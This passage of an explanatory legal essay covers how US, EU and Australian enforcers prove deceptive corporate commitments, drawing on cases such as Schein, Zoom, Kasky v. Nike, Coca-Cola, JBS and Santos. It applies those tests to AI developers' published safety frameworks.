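# How Regulators Prove That a Company Broke Its Published Commitments, and How the Methods Apply to AI Safety Frameworks

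## How a broken public promise becomes a legal violation

Companies publish statements about how they protect personal data, secure their products, cut their emissions and test for danger. When a company's practice differs from what it published, a regulator or a state attorney general (the chief legal officer of a US state) can sometimes sue. In the United States, most of these cases rely on consumer protection law, which prohibits misleading or harmful business conduct, and many settle before a court rules. Since 2023, several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have published documents on how they will control the dangers of their most capable models. These are also public statements about internal conduct, and an enforcer would have to analyze them in much the same way.

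### Four things to prove

Take a software firm that tells the clinics buying its product that it encrypts all customer data. Its engineers know that it does not: one database holds patient records in a lightly scrambled form that a competent intruder could read. An enforcer who wants to hold the firm liable has to establish four things, generally as more likely true than not:

1. the statement: what the firm said, and what its audience would take that to mean;
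2. the practice: what the firm did with the data;
3. the gap: that the practice fell short of the statement while the firm was still making it;
4. the legal significance: that a difference of this kind breaks a particular statute.

The promise, the practice, the gap between them and the gap's legal significance each require different evidence. Anyone can save a copy of the promise from the firm's website. Evidence of the practice is in code, configuration files and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see unless the law compels the firm to hand them over. Showing a gap requires comparing the promise with the practice, and the two sides may disagree about what the promise means. "Encrypts all customer data" might refer to data on its way from the clinic to the firm, to data in storage, or to both, and the firm will favor whichever reading it satisfied. The gap's legal significance depends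 on the statute and the promise's audience, and very little on the database.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, brought a real case similar to this one against Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold Dentrix G5, office software for dentists. The FTC (2016) alleged that for two years the company's newsletters and brochures promoted the product's encryption and its value in meeting data protection rules, while the company knew that the software used a less complex method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the federal standards institute recommends. Dentists have legal duties to protect patient data, so the difference mattered to their decision to buy. Schein agreed to pay $250,000 and to notify its customers that the product did not provide industry-standard encryption. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) noted that Schein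 admitted none of the allegations, which is typical of a consent order, a settlement with the force of an order. The case is good evidence of what the FTC thought it could prove, but no judge ruled on the allegations.

### The FTC's deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (1983) set out what it takes "deceptive" to mean in a policy statement addressed to Congress, from which two of its commissioners dissented. The agency will find deception where three conditions hold:

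- there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
- the consumer it would mislead is one acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about the product.

This test is still in use. In July 2026, the FTC proposed applying it to AI companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed ideological objectives (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

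Each condition is somewhat easier to meet than it sounds. The practice need only be likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a clinic that the firm actually fooled. The reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the group the firm was addressing, in this case a clinic manager rather than a cryptographer. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, so it is risky for the firm to argue that it meant only data in transit.

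Under the policy statement, the FTC presumes that a claim is material, meaning that it matters to buyers, if the claim is express, if it significantly involves health or safety, or if the seller knew or should have known that it was false. Where no presumption applies, the agency may look for other evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature.

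The engineers' knowledge is not an element of deception, so the firm could be liable even if everyone who worked there believed the website. But their knowledge is very useful evidence, because a seller that keeps making a claim it knows is false presumably thinks the claim helps sales.

The FTC's three conditions do not map one-to-one onto the four things to prove. The first two cover the statement and its audience, and the third, materiality, largely covers legal significance. The practice and the gap have no separate condition but fall under the word "mislead". The FTC defines a misrepresentation as a statement contrary to fact, so proving one requires proving the facts. In the encryption case, that means showing how the database worked, which may well be the hardest part.

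### Why breaking a promise is not enough

Deception law protects people's decisions, so under this test a broken promise is illegal only if the promise distorted someone's decision. Suppose the firm announced in January that it would adopt stronger encryption by December, meant it, had good grounds for the date, and dropped the plan in the summer when money ran short. It broke a public promise, but unless it kept advertising the plan, it is hard to point to anyone it misled. Or suppose it encrypts everything, but with a different and equally strong method from the one it named. The statement is false, yet the firm has a decent argument that no clinic would have chosen differently.

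Contract law comes closer to enforcing the promise itself. If a clinic's license agreement guarantees encryption, the clinic can sue when the firm fails to deliver it, even if the firm made the promise honestly. But normally only the parties to the agreement can bring that claim. A public blog post is not usually a contract, and a regulator who reads it is not a customer. Deception law partly fills this gap because it covers statements to people who never signed anything. The two also overlap, since the FTC treats failure to perform services promised by contract as a practice that can be deceptive.

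Common-law fraud, the older claim that courts developed case by case, requires much more. The California Supreme Court has listed five elements, in a passage reproduced in Alexi's *What are the elements of fraud under the California Fraud Act?*: a misrepresentation, knowledge that it is false, intent to induce reliance, justifiable reliance, and resulting damage. A clinic that never looked at the website could not prove reliance. A clinic that did look might still struggle to prove knowledge if the people who wrote the page never spoke to the engineers. An enforcer who sues for deception has to show only that there was a misrepresentation, that it was likely to mislead, and that it mattered.

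A practice can also violate Section 5 by being unfair, even if the company made no false statement. Under the FTC's (1980) policy statement on unfairness, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, if they could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. According to a 2003 FTC speech, Congress wrote these principles into the statute in 1994, after the agency had alarmed legislators in the 1970s by using a looser notion of public policy. A clinic software firm that promised nothing about security but left patient records open to the internet might still face an unfairness claim.

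The FTC's 2020 case against the video conferencing company Zoom involved both deception and unfairness. The FTC alleged that Zoom deceived customers by advertising end-to-end encryption, under which only the participants can read a communication, while keeping keys that could have let it see the content of their meetings. It also alleged that Zoom acted unfairly by installing software on Mac computers without adequate notice or consent. That software allegedly bypassed a browser safeguard and stayed on the computer after users deleted the app. The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC approved by a vote of three to two.

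For an enforcer, the practical difference is that in a deception case the company has already set the standard through its own claims. In an unfairness case, the agency must argue that the practice did more harm than good, and it will face experts who disagree. The FTC needed to show only that Schein had led dentists to expect industry-standard protection, not that all dental software should use the Advanced Encryption Standard. The agency also does not need separate proof of injury in a deception case, because it regards injury and materiality as two names for the same concept.

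Recent AI cases also suggest that the FTC, at least under its present leadership, is more comfortable acting against a false claim about a product than acting on a theory about what the product might do. The FTC had accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of running an unfair service and supplying the means for deception, because subscribers could use the tool to generate fake reviews. In December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting order because it concluded that its complaint did not support a violation of Section 5. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, contrasts this with the order against Workado, which the agency finalized. Workado allegedly said that its detector of AI-written text was developed using a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic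 content.

### Who enforces, and under which statute

The FTC is one enforcer among several, and the audience whose decisions count changes with the statute.

| Enforcer | Main statute | Conduct it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive commercial practices |
| State attorneys general | State consumer protection statutes, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | Deceptive practices and, in many states, unfair ones |
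| Securities and Exchange Commission | Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, with Rule 10b-5 | Materially misleading statements in connection with trading in securities |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution statutes such as the Clean Air Act | Among much else, selling vehicles that do not match their emissions certificates |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Unfair commercial practices, including misleading ones |
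| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Australian Consumer Law | Misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce |

A securities regulator looks at what would matter to an investor, so a false security claim that no customer noticed could still be a violation if it propped up the share price. The first of the four points is often easier for an environmental regulator, because the statement is a form the company filed with the agency. In most of these systems, courts make the final decision when a company contests the case, though some agencies, including the British one, can first decide a consumer case and impose a fine themselves.

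California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is important partly because so many technology companies do business in the state. California is also among the states that sued OpenAI in 2026 over its safety claims, though the allegations remain unproved. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17200* reproduces the statute, which covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", along with misleading advertising. Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent are separate grounds, and an enforcer needs to prove only one.

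Under the "unlawful" branch, a business practice that violates another statute can also violate the UCL. If a statute requires a company to follow its own published policy, departing from that policy is illegal whether or not it misled anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on AI developers regarding their safety frameworks. The "unfair" branch covers harmful practices that no other statute forbids, and California courts have used more than one test for unfairness.

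The UCL's "fraudulent" branch does not require common-law fraud. Under the California Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *In re Tobacco II Cases*, a claim for an injunction requires no proof of actual falsity, knowledge, reliance or damage, only that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public. According to an earlier decision of the same court, quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, the legislature deliberately gave up the features of tort law (the law of private wrongs) in exchange for "speed and administrative simplicity". The remedies are narrower in return, since nobody can recover damages under the UCL. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property through the practice, a requirement that voters added in 2004 and that does not apply to the attorney general.

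The UCL can cover a company's statements about its own operations as well as claims about what it sells. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a plaintiff acting for the public alleged that Nike had answered criticism of its labor practices with false statements so that customers would keep buying its shoes. The California Supreme Court held that such statements were commercial speech, which the state may regulate when it is misleading. The court reasoned in part that Nike could readily check the wages, hours and conditions in the factories. It did not decide whether the statements were false.

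### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and the developers whose frameworks it compares include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Sixteen developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such documents. Conditional commitments are central to most frameworks. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the developer will apply stated safeguards or, in some cases, stop development until they are ready. The frameworks are fairly similar to Schein's brochures and Nike's letters, in that the company chose the words, published them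 to people whose confidence it wanted, and described conduct that it can check and outsiders mostly cannot. But they are harder to test than an encryption claim, since many of their terms call for the developer's own judgment. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because developers release little information and no standard audit exists.

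## Which statements a company can be held to

A company's statement is easy to obtain but takes longer to interpret, because a court looks for the meaning readers would reasonably take from it, which may differ from what the company intended.

### How a court reads a statement

Suppose an AI developer's website says, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." A year later, an attorney general learns that the developer released one model after testing only an earlier version of it.

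Interpretation starts with the express words. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC treats an express claim as establishing its own meaning, so it doesn't need a survey to prove that "every" has no exceptions. The developer's best reply is probably that the released version was an update and not a separate "model". The strength of that reply may depend heavily on how the developer uses "model" elsewhere.

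A company can also be held to claims that it only implies. In the FTC's hypothetical example, "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim, while "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" is an implied one, because a reasonable consumer would conclude from it that the product prevents colds. Similarly, the testing sentence probably implies that the tests could detect a dangerous capability and that the developer looks at the results before deciding whether to release the model. It is less clear that the sentence implies a promise to hold back a model that does badly. When the text and its context do not settle what a statement implies, the FTC requires outside evidence of how consumers understand it.

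The court then considers the net impression, meaning what the statement conveys as a whole. The FTC examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a developer could mislead people by putting ten accurate sentences about its tests under the headline "Proven safe". Leaving out a fact can also mislead if readers needed it to understand the rest correctly, but the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where more information would have helped.

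The FTC judges a statement by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this does not make the name deceptive. It would read a drug advertisement for doctors in light of what doctors know. A security researcher might understand "test" to mean a few days of sampling, while a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would likely assume something more thorough.

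Finally, the court looks at the qualifications and where the company put them. Suppose page 30 of a linked document defines "model" to exclude updates. The FTC's view is that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because reasonable people may read only the headline. A later FTC policy statement (2016) requires companies to disclose qualifying information prominently and unambiguously enough to overcome any misleading impression. The definition would help the developer much more directly below the sentence than on page 30.

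### From fact to puffery

What an enforcer has to show also depends on the kind of statement. The same imaginary developer might publish all of these:

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present fact | "We test every model before release." | The developer released a model without testing it |
| Description of a process | "Our safety board reviews the results and can stop a launch." | The board sees the results too late, or has no real power over launches |
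| Aspiration | "We aim to have outside auditors check all our tests by 2028." | The developer does not intend to hire auditors, or is doing nothing that could achieve the goal |
| Puffery | "Nobody cares more about safety." | Usually nothing, because reasonable readers do not rely on it |

A description of a process is a factual claim, but one exception may not disprove it. If the board missed one launch in twenty, the developer will say the sentence described its normal procedure. That may be a fair reading unless the sentence contained a word like "always".

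Much of what a developer says about risk is opinion. The FTC generally does not act against correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. But it can act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, that misrepresents its basis, or that people would reasonably take as a statement of fact. Saying "We believe this model is safe to release" would therefore be risky if the people who approved the statement believed the opposite.

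Puffery is sales talk that nobody is expected to believe. In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals distinguished two types. One is a vague claim of superiority, such as "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The other is an exaggeration too silly to take literally, such as "Red Bull gives you wings."

Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In the pizza case, another court found that the slogan became actionable (capable of supporting a lawsuit) once Papa John's combined it with comparisons of its dough and sauce to a competitor's, because those comparisons implied a difference in quality that nobody could measure. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the grossly exaggerated claims around the phrase made it more believable. A developer's claim that "nobody cares more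 about safety" is harmless by itself but much riskier beside a chart that ranks the developer's tests above its rivals'.

### Whether a goal can mislead: Earth Island v. Coca-Cola

Earth Island, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola under the District of Columbia's consumer protection statute. It alleged that the company generates more plastic waste than any other, about 2.9 million metric tons a year, while presenting itself as working toward sustainability. Some of the statements it collected were targets with dates: to make all packaging recyclable by 2025 and, by 2030, to use at least 50% recycled material in packaging and help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one sold. Others were vaguer, such as a tweet that called "scaling sustainability solutions" a company focus.

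The trial court dismissed the case for three reasons. It held that the statements were aspirations, with no promise or measurable data that could make them true or false. It also held that they described the company's general ethos rather than its goods or services, and that Earth Island could not combine scattered remarks into one misrepresentation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit*, quotes the trial court's view that courts "cannot be expected to determine" whether a company is really committed to "doing business the right way". This worry is reasonable, because it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the question.

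The D.C. Court of Appeals nonetheless reversed on all three points. On aspirations, it accepted that a missed target would not by itself support a claim. But a company that announces a goal also implies that it currently intends to pursue the goal and is taking, or will take, steps that could achieve it. A company's intention is a fact, though it is hard to prove. The court compared Coca-Cola, as Earth Island described it, to a husband who assures his wife that he is doing what it takes to lose weight when he has only replaced one cheeseburger with a salad. She could reasonably feel misled whether or not he eventually loses weight.

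The court reasoned that packaging is part of the product, and that the statute's definition of goods and services is broad enough to include how a company makes a product and what happens to it afterwards. It allowed Earth Island to combine statements, but not to take them out of context or rely on ones that no consumer would ever see together. People could well read the statements on one website together, and those were enough for the case to proceed. The court left it to the evidence whether anyone would also combine them with the tweets or the 2019 sustainability report. An enforcer who wanted to combine an AI developer's framework, its product pages and an interview with its chief executive would face the same issue.

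The court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. At this stage it had to accept Earth Island's allegations as true, including that Coca-Cola had taken no serious steps toward its targets. The court allowed that reasonable consumers might dismiss talk of being "more sustainable" as empty corporate jargon, but it doubted this because companies work so hard to appear environmentally friendly that the talk presumably has some effect.

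Other courts have been stricter about what counts as a claim of fact. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Sycamore* (2022), a federal appeals court overturned a jury's verdict against a bakery that advertised its bread as "local" in Utah but baked all of it in other states, because the court considered "local" too indeterminate to be a factual claim. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected that analysis, reasoning that "local" has a range of meanings but none of them covers bread from another state two thousand miles away. It also pointed out that the District's statute prohibits misleading "innuendo" and "ambiguity", whereas the bakery case arose under a federal false advertising law. A vague statement may therefore be safe under one statute but not another.

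In practice, the ruling shifts a dispute over an aspiration from whether the company achieved it to what the company did to pursue it. Earth Island pointed to Coca-Cola's business plans, its lobbying and its record on earlier promises. The equivalent evidence against an AI developer would be its budgets, staffing and schedules for the work the goal required. Net-zero pledges also raise the question of what grounds a company must have before it announces a date.

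### When a company describes its own conduct: Kasky v. Nike

Coca-Cola also invoked the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. The D.C. court addressed this defense briefly, but the California Supreme Court had examined it at length in *Kasky v. Nike*, the 2002 case about Nike's replies to its critics. Nike had said, among other things, that the workers who made its products earned on average double the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care.

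The outcome depended on how the court classified these statements. A state may ban misleading commercial speech outright. If it restricts other speech because of its content, the restriction must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few restrictions pass that test. Two lower courts had sided with Nike. According to FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, the intermediate appeals court thought that a campaign about a company's image called for a different analysis from a product advertisement. The California Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three, and set out three elements to consider:

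- the speaker, who will typically be engaged in commerce;
- the intended audience, which will typically be actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to influence them;
- the content, which should consist of factual claims about the speaker's own operations, products or services, made in order to promote sales.

Nike's letters to university athletic departments clearly met the audience requirement, because those departments buy many shoes. The plaintiff also had useful evidence that Nike's letters to newspapers met it, since the company's director of communications had written to one editor encouraging shoppers to remember Nike's leadership on factory conditions.

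The majority added that an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers remains commercial even if the company also hopes to influence investors or lawmakers. A safety framework is a harder case because its main readers may be lawmakers and researchers. An enforcer would want a document like the Nike letter, perhaps a sales presentation that cites the framework to reassure a corporate customer. The California court expressly left open what happens when one of the three elements is not fully met.

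### The free speech defense and the reply

The dissenting justices in *Kasky* made a serious argument that the ruling handicapped one side of a public debate, as Justice Chin put it. The First Amendment fully protected Nike's critics when they accused it of running sweatshops. When Nike answered them, it risked injunctions, restitution and civil penalties for any factual claim that turned out to be wrong, even one it honestly believed. Nike could not avoid this risk by sticking to opinions, because the controversy was about its factories, and it could hardly defend its views on overseas labor without describing them. The US Supreme Court had held in an earlier case about charitable fundraising that commercial speech gets full protection when it is "inextricably intertwined" with protected speech. Nike made both arguments in its petition to the US Supreme Court. The dissenters thought the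 public would lose too, because it has a right to hear both sides.

This argument has some force for AI safety. A developer that publishes forty pages on its testing gives an enforcer many more claims to check than one that publishes a page of general intentions. Unless the law requires publication, a cautious developer therefore has reason to say less.

The California Supreme Court's majority replied that a law against false statements of fact does not suppress a point of view. Nike kept full protection for its opinions on globalization and on what American companies owe to foreign workers, and no law made it mix those opinions with claims about wages. The majority also thought the usual reasons for tolerating honest errors were weak here, because Nike could check the facts and its interest in selling shoes made it unlikely that the risk of liability would silence it.

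This reply is strongest for facts within a company's control. A developer can look up which tests it ran on a model and when, much as a company can look up how many hours a factory's employees worked. The reply is weaker for a disputed prediction, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, because the developer cannot look up the answer. Even so, courts have not exempted claims about science. In 1977 a federal appeals court let the FTC act against an egg trade association that had said there was no evidence linking eggs to heart disease. The point about sales is also less convincing for a safety framework than for shoes, if the framework does little to sell the product.

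The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but then dismissed it in a one-sentence order, *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Kasky* (2003). The federal government, the American Civil Liberties Union and the main US labor federation all filed briefs on Nike's side, while California and 18 other states and territories defended the ruling. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Supreme Court dismisses Nike commercial speech appeal*, Justices Breyer and O'Connor wanted to resolve the First Amendment issue. Because the Court did not decide the case, *Kasky* remains a California precedent that other states may follow or reject, and a company that faces a similar suit elsewhere can still make Nike's argument.

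### Policy documents and advertisements

Under these American decisions, a company gains little by arguing that its statement appeared in a policy document rather than an advertisement. The California Supreme Court held that speech can be commercial even if it isn't in the format of an advertisement. In the Coca-Cola case, both sides agreed that a statement does not have to appear on a product's label, and most of the challenged statements came from a corporate website and a sustainability report.

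The location still affects how people read the statement. Fewer customers will open a technical policy than a product page, so it may be harder to show that the policy influenced them. But readers are more likely to take a document full of definitions and procedures literally, which makes puffery a less plausible defense.

### The European test

European Union law separates the two kinds of document more sharply. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, has a specific rule on companies that break a code of conduct. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking such a code is misleading only if:

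- the company has undertaken to be bound by the code;
- the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
- the company indicates in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it;
- the breach causes the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made, or is likely to.

The rule would apply to a retailer that advertises its adherence to a code requiring annual factory inspections and then skips them, but not to one that breaks a code requiring members to "strive for" better conditions. Coca-Cola's dated targets are specific enough to verify, but the company presented them as goals, so it could argue that they were not firm. The D.C. court treated a goal as evidence of present intent, but an enforcer using Article 6(2)(b) could not rely on that approach. But the directive also prohibits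 misleading commercial practices more generally, so a false statement of fact can be unlawful without any code.

A document that one company writes for itself may not count as a code of conduct. The European Union's definition refers to rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which suggests a shared code, but it also allows a single trader to be responsible for writing one. Chiari (2017), a paper on corporate social responsibility, discusses companies' own codes alongside the ones they sign. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is a simpler case, because the European Union lists it among the practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

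The directive also protects only people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession, so it does not protect a company that licenses a model for its business. According to its preamble, it does not cover communications made primarily for purposes other than influencing consumers, such as annual reports and corporate promotional literature. A developer would presumably argue that its safety framework belongs in that category, and its argument would be stronger than in California.

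### "We may change this policy"

Many corporate policies include a sentence reserving the company's right to change them. Readers therefore have notice that the policy may change, which should help a company accused of promising to keep it permanently. If a developer replaces its framework in March, announces the change, and follows the new version from then on, it has a good defense to the charge that it broke the old version in April.

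But a clause reserving the right to change a statement later does not make the statement true now. If the developer says that it tests every model and does not, it misleads people for as long as the statement stays up. The FTC takes the view that a routine disclaimer may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. The clause should also do little to protect a developer that keeps advertising a safeguard it has already decided to drop, because the developer is then misrepresenting its present intention. Nor does the clause settle whether new text can apply to people who acted on the old text, a problem that arises when companies rewrite their privacy policies after collecting the data.

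An enforcer therefore needs to know whether the company changed its text or its practice first. If the text changed first, the two may never have conflicted. If the practice changed first, they conflicted until the company corrected the text, and the enforcer will need dated copies of every version to show how long that was.

A clause that lets the company depart from its policy while the policy is still in force protects it more, because the clause limits the promise from the start. How much it protects the company depends on whether readers would notice it. If a framework's opening lines state that the developer will not release a dangerous model without safeguards, but an appendix lets management make exceptions, a court could find that the net impression came from the opening lines. In Europe, the developer might use the same clause for a different defense, arguing that its commitment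 was never firm because it could set the commitment aside at will.

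## Pledges about the future and the grounds for making them

Suppose a company announces in 2021 that it will reach net zero by 2040, meaning that it will cut its greenhouse gas emissions and offset whatever remains. Nobody can show in 2021 that the announcement is false, because 2040 has not arrived, and the D.C. Court of Appeals accepted in the Coca-Cola case that a missed target is not enough by itself. The same difficulty arises when an AI developer pledges to pause work on a dangerous model. An enforcer therefore has to find something that was already wrong with the pledge when the company made it. There are three main possibilities:

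- The company did not intend to keep the pledge, so it misrepresented its intentions.
- The company had no reasonable basis for the pledge. Its executives may have sincerely hoped to reach net zero without ever working out whether they could.
- The pledge implied something untrue about the present, such as that the company already had a plan and was carrying it out.

Insincerity is usually the hardest of these to prove, because executives rarely write down that they don't mean what they say. Showing that a company had no plan is easier, and it helps with all three arguments. The lack of a plan suggests that the company wasn't serious, leaves the pledge without a basis, and contradicts any implied claim that a plan exists. Most of the cases below therefore concern plans, though courts disagree about how good a plan has to be and whether the public has to see it.

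### JBS and "net zero by 2040"

In April 2021, JBS, the world's largest beef producer, ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that promised "Bacon, chicken wings, and steak with net zero emissions. It's possible." According to Shearman & Sterling's *New York Attorney General Sues Beef Processing Company In "Greenwashing" Complaint* (2024), the advertisement committed JBS to net zero by 2040 and said the company would put $1 billion toward its targets and eliminate about 30% of its emissions by 2030.

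An advocacy group first challenged these claims before the advertising industry's own review body, which can only recommend changes. JBS lost, appealed to a second panel, and lost again in June 2023. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends JBS Discontinue 'Net Zero' Emissions* (2023), the second panel thought consumers would take the claims to mean that JBS was already implementing a documented plan that had been evaluated and found reasonably likely to work. JBS was still exploring its options. It replied that consumers would not expect more progress with 17 years to go, according to Kelley Drye's *NARB Agrees Advertiser Can't Support Aspirational Net Zero Claims*. That is a fair point about progress, but it doesn't answer the panel's objection that JBS had no formulated plan. JBS said it disagreed with the panel but would comply.

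New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in February 2024 under the state's consumer protection statutes. She alleged that JBS had "no viable plan" to meet its commitment, and supported this with several more specific allegations:

- JBS had not measured its total emissions, so it could not know how much it had to cut.
- It planned to increase production, which would increase its emissions.
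- Its calculations left out emissions from deforestation in its supply chain.
- No proven farming practice could bring a company of its size to net zero. JBS had pointed to regenerative agriculture, which is meant to store carbon in soil, but the attorney general cited studies that found the net storage to be small.

The allegation about measurement is probably the most damaging. Experts can argue at length about soil carbon, but a company would struggle to explain how it could have a workable plan to eliminate a quantity it had never calculated.

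### The ruling on New York's first complaint

The trial court dismissed the complaint at a hearing in January 2025 but gave the attorney general 90 days to file a revised one. The judge accepted her legal theory that promising a result without a plan can support a fraud claim, according to Kelley Drye's *NY Court Stalls JBS Greenwashing Suit*, but he doubted that she had alleged enough facts to fit it. "You're doing stuff," he told JBS, whose lawyers said it had spent millions of dollars on groundwork, hired experts to help develop a plan, and issued a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals.

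This spending is decent evidence that JBS was sincere, but much weaker evidence that it had a reasonable basis for the date, because a company can spend a great deal on a problem without knowing whether it can be solved. The judge's remarks did not separate the two issues very clearly.

The judge was also concerned about wording. After losing before the industry panels, JBS had changed "commitment to achieve" to "ambition to achieve" in some of its claims. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Dismisses New York Attorney General's Lawsuit Over "Net Zero" Claims* quotes the judge as saying it was unclear that a reasonable consumer would "expect a particular result" from the revised language. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People v. JBS USA Food Co*, he also wanted a clearer explanation of why a New York court had jurisdiction over JBS. The dismissal is therefore limited evidence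 that pledges without plans are lawful in New York.

### The 2025 settlement

The attorney general did not file a new complaint within the 90 days. The two sides twice agreed to extend the deadline, while she issued an investigative subpoena and JBS handed over documents in eight batches. According to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*, her office found that JBS had not calculated its total emissions, developed a plan, or determined whether net zero was technologically or economically feasible. She prepared an amended complaint with additional evidence but never filed it because the parties settled on October 31, 2025, so no court has tested her office's findings.

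Under the settlement, JBS agreed to:

- present net zero by 2040 as a "goal" and not as a "pledge" or "commitment" in its consumer-facing statements in the United States;
- name the specific steps whenever it says that it is "taking steps" or "taking real action";
- review its statements about the goal every year for three years and certify its compliance to the attorney general;
- pay $1.1 million to a Cornell University program that helps farmers improve soil health.

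The attorney general's office had already suggested this wording in an email in July 2024, six months before the dismissal. The attorney general therefore got language she had wanted for more than a year, despite losing the only hearing on the merits. She had also asked the court for civil penalties and the profits traceable to the advertising, but she got neither. Keller and Heckman's *JBS USA Settles NY AG "Net Zero" Challenge* (2025) suggests that the modest sum and the permission to keep using "goal" reflect the judge's doubts about her case, which seems right. JBS can keep advertising the 2040 date without showing that it can meet that date, as long as it uses softer verbs and lists what it is doing.

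Mighty Earth (2025), an environmental organization, sued JBS in the District of Columbia a month before the New York settlement. It alleged that the company had "neither the intention nor the capability" of reaching net zero and that its targets covered only the 3% of emissions that came from its own facilities. JBS asked for an early dismissal under a statute that protects speech on public issues from lawsuits meant to silence it, but the court refused in September 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *Mighty Earth v. JBS USA Food Co* reports that the judge considered most of the challenged statements to be factual claims made to promote sales. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the statements were misleading.

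Another private group, the Environmental Working Group, sued the meat company Tyson in the same court and won a stricter settlement than New York got from JBS. According to Earthjustice's *Tyson Foods Agrees to Stop Making 'Net-zero' and 'Climate-smart Beef' Claims*, Tyson must stop making its net-zero claims and cannot make new ones for five years unless an expert finds that they have enough support. These terms address the missing plan more directly than a change in wording does.

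### The Australian rule on future matters

New York's attorney general needed a subpoena to find out what plans JBS had. Australian law reduces this problem by making the company show in court what grounds it had for its pledge. If a company makes a statement about a future matter without reasonable grounds, the law treats it as misleading, even if the company was sincere. The grounds must have existed when the company made the statement, so it can't rely on a feasibility study commissioned after someone sues.

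The Australian Consumer Law also requires a court to assume that the company lacked reasonable grounds unless there is evidence to the contrary. In practice, the company usually has to disclose its internal records. If it produces no evidence, it loses on this point. If it produces evidence of its grounds, the assumption no longer applies, and the claimant has to persuade the court that the grounds were not reasonable.

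The rule therefore shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of proof. If a company produces a feasibility study and two equally convincing experts disagree about whether it was any good, the claimant loses, because it has not shown that the company's grounds were probably unreasonable. But the claimant no longer has to prove a negative from outside the company, which is roughly what New York had to attempt in its first complaint.

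### Why Santos won

A private claimant brought the main climate case to test this approach. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, sued the oil and gas company Santos in August 2021 over an investor presentation, an annual report and a climate report. Santos had said it had a clear and credible plan to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 26–30% by 2030, and to net zero by 2040. ACCR alleged that the plan left out emissions from future exploration and from producing "blue" hydrogen, which is made from natural gas. It also alleged that the plan relied on speculative growth in carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and puts it underground.

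The Federal Court dismissed every claim on February 17, 2026, and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. *ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Markovic began by identifying the relevant reader as an ordinary member of a large and varied group of investors. She assumed this reader was interested in climate change and understood that an oil and gas company's long-term plans would evolve, but she did not assume any scientific training.

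She then found that the plan, which Santos had called a "roadmap", expressed uncertainty openly and by implication. In her view, a reasonable investor would know that a target twenty years away depended on markets and regulations that Santos did not control, and would not think that Santos had substantiated a range of future scenarios or carried out detailed economic analysis. This helped Santos considerably, because a company needs less evidence for a statement that conveys less to its readers.

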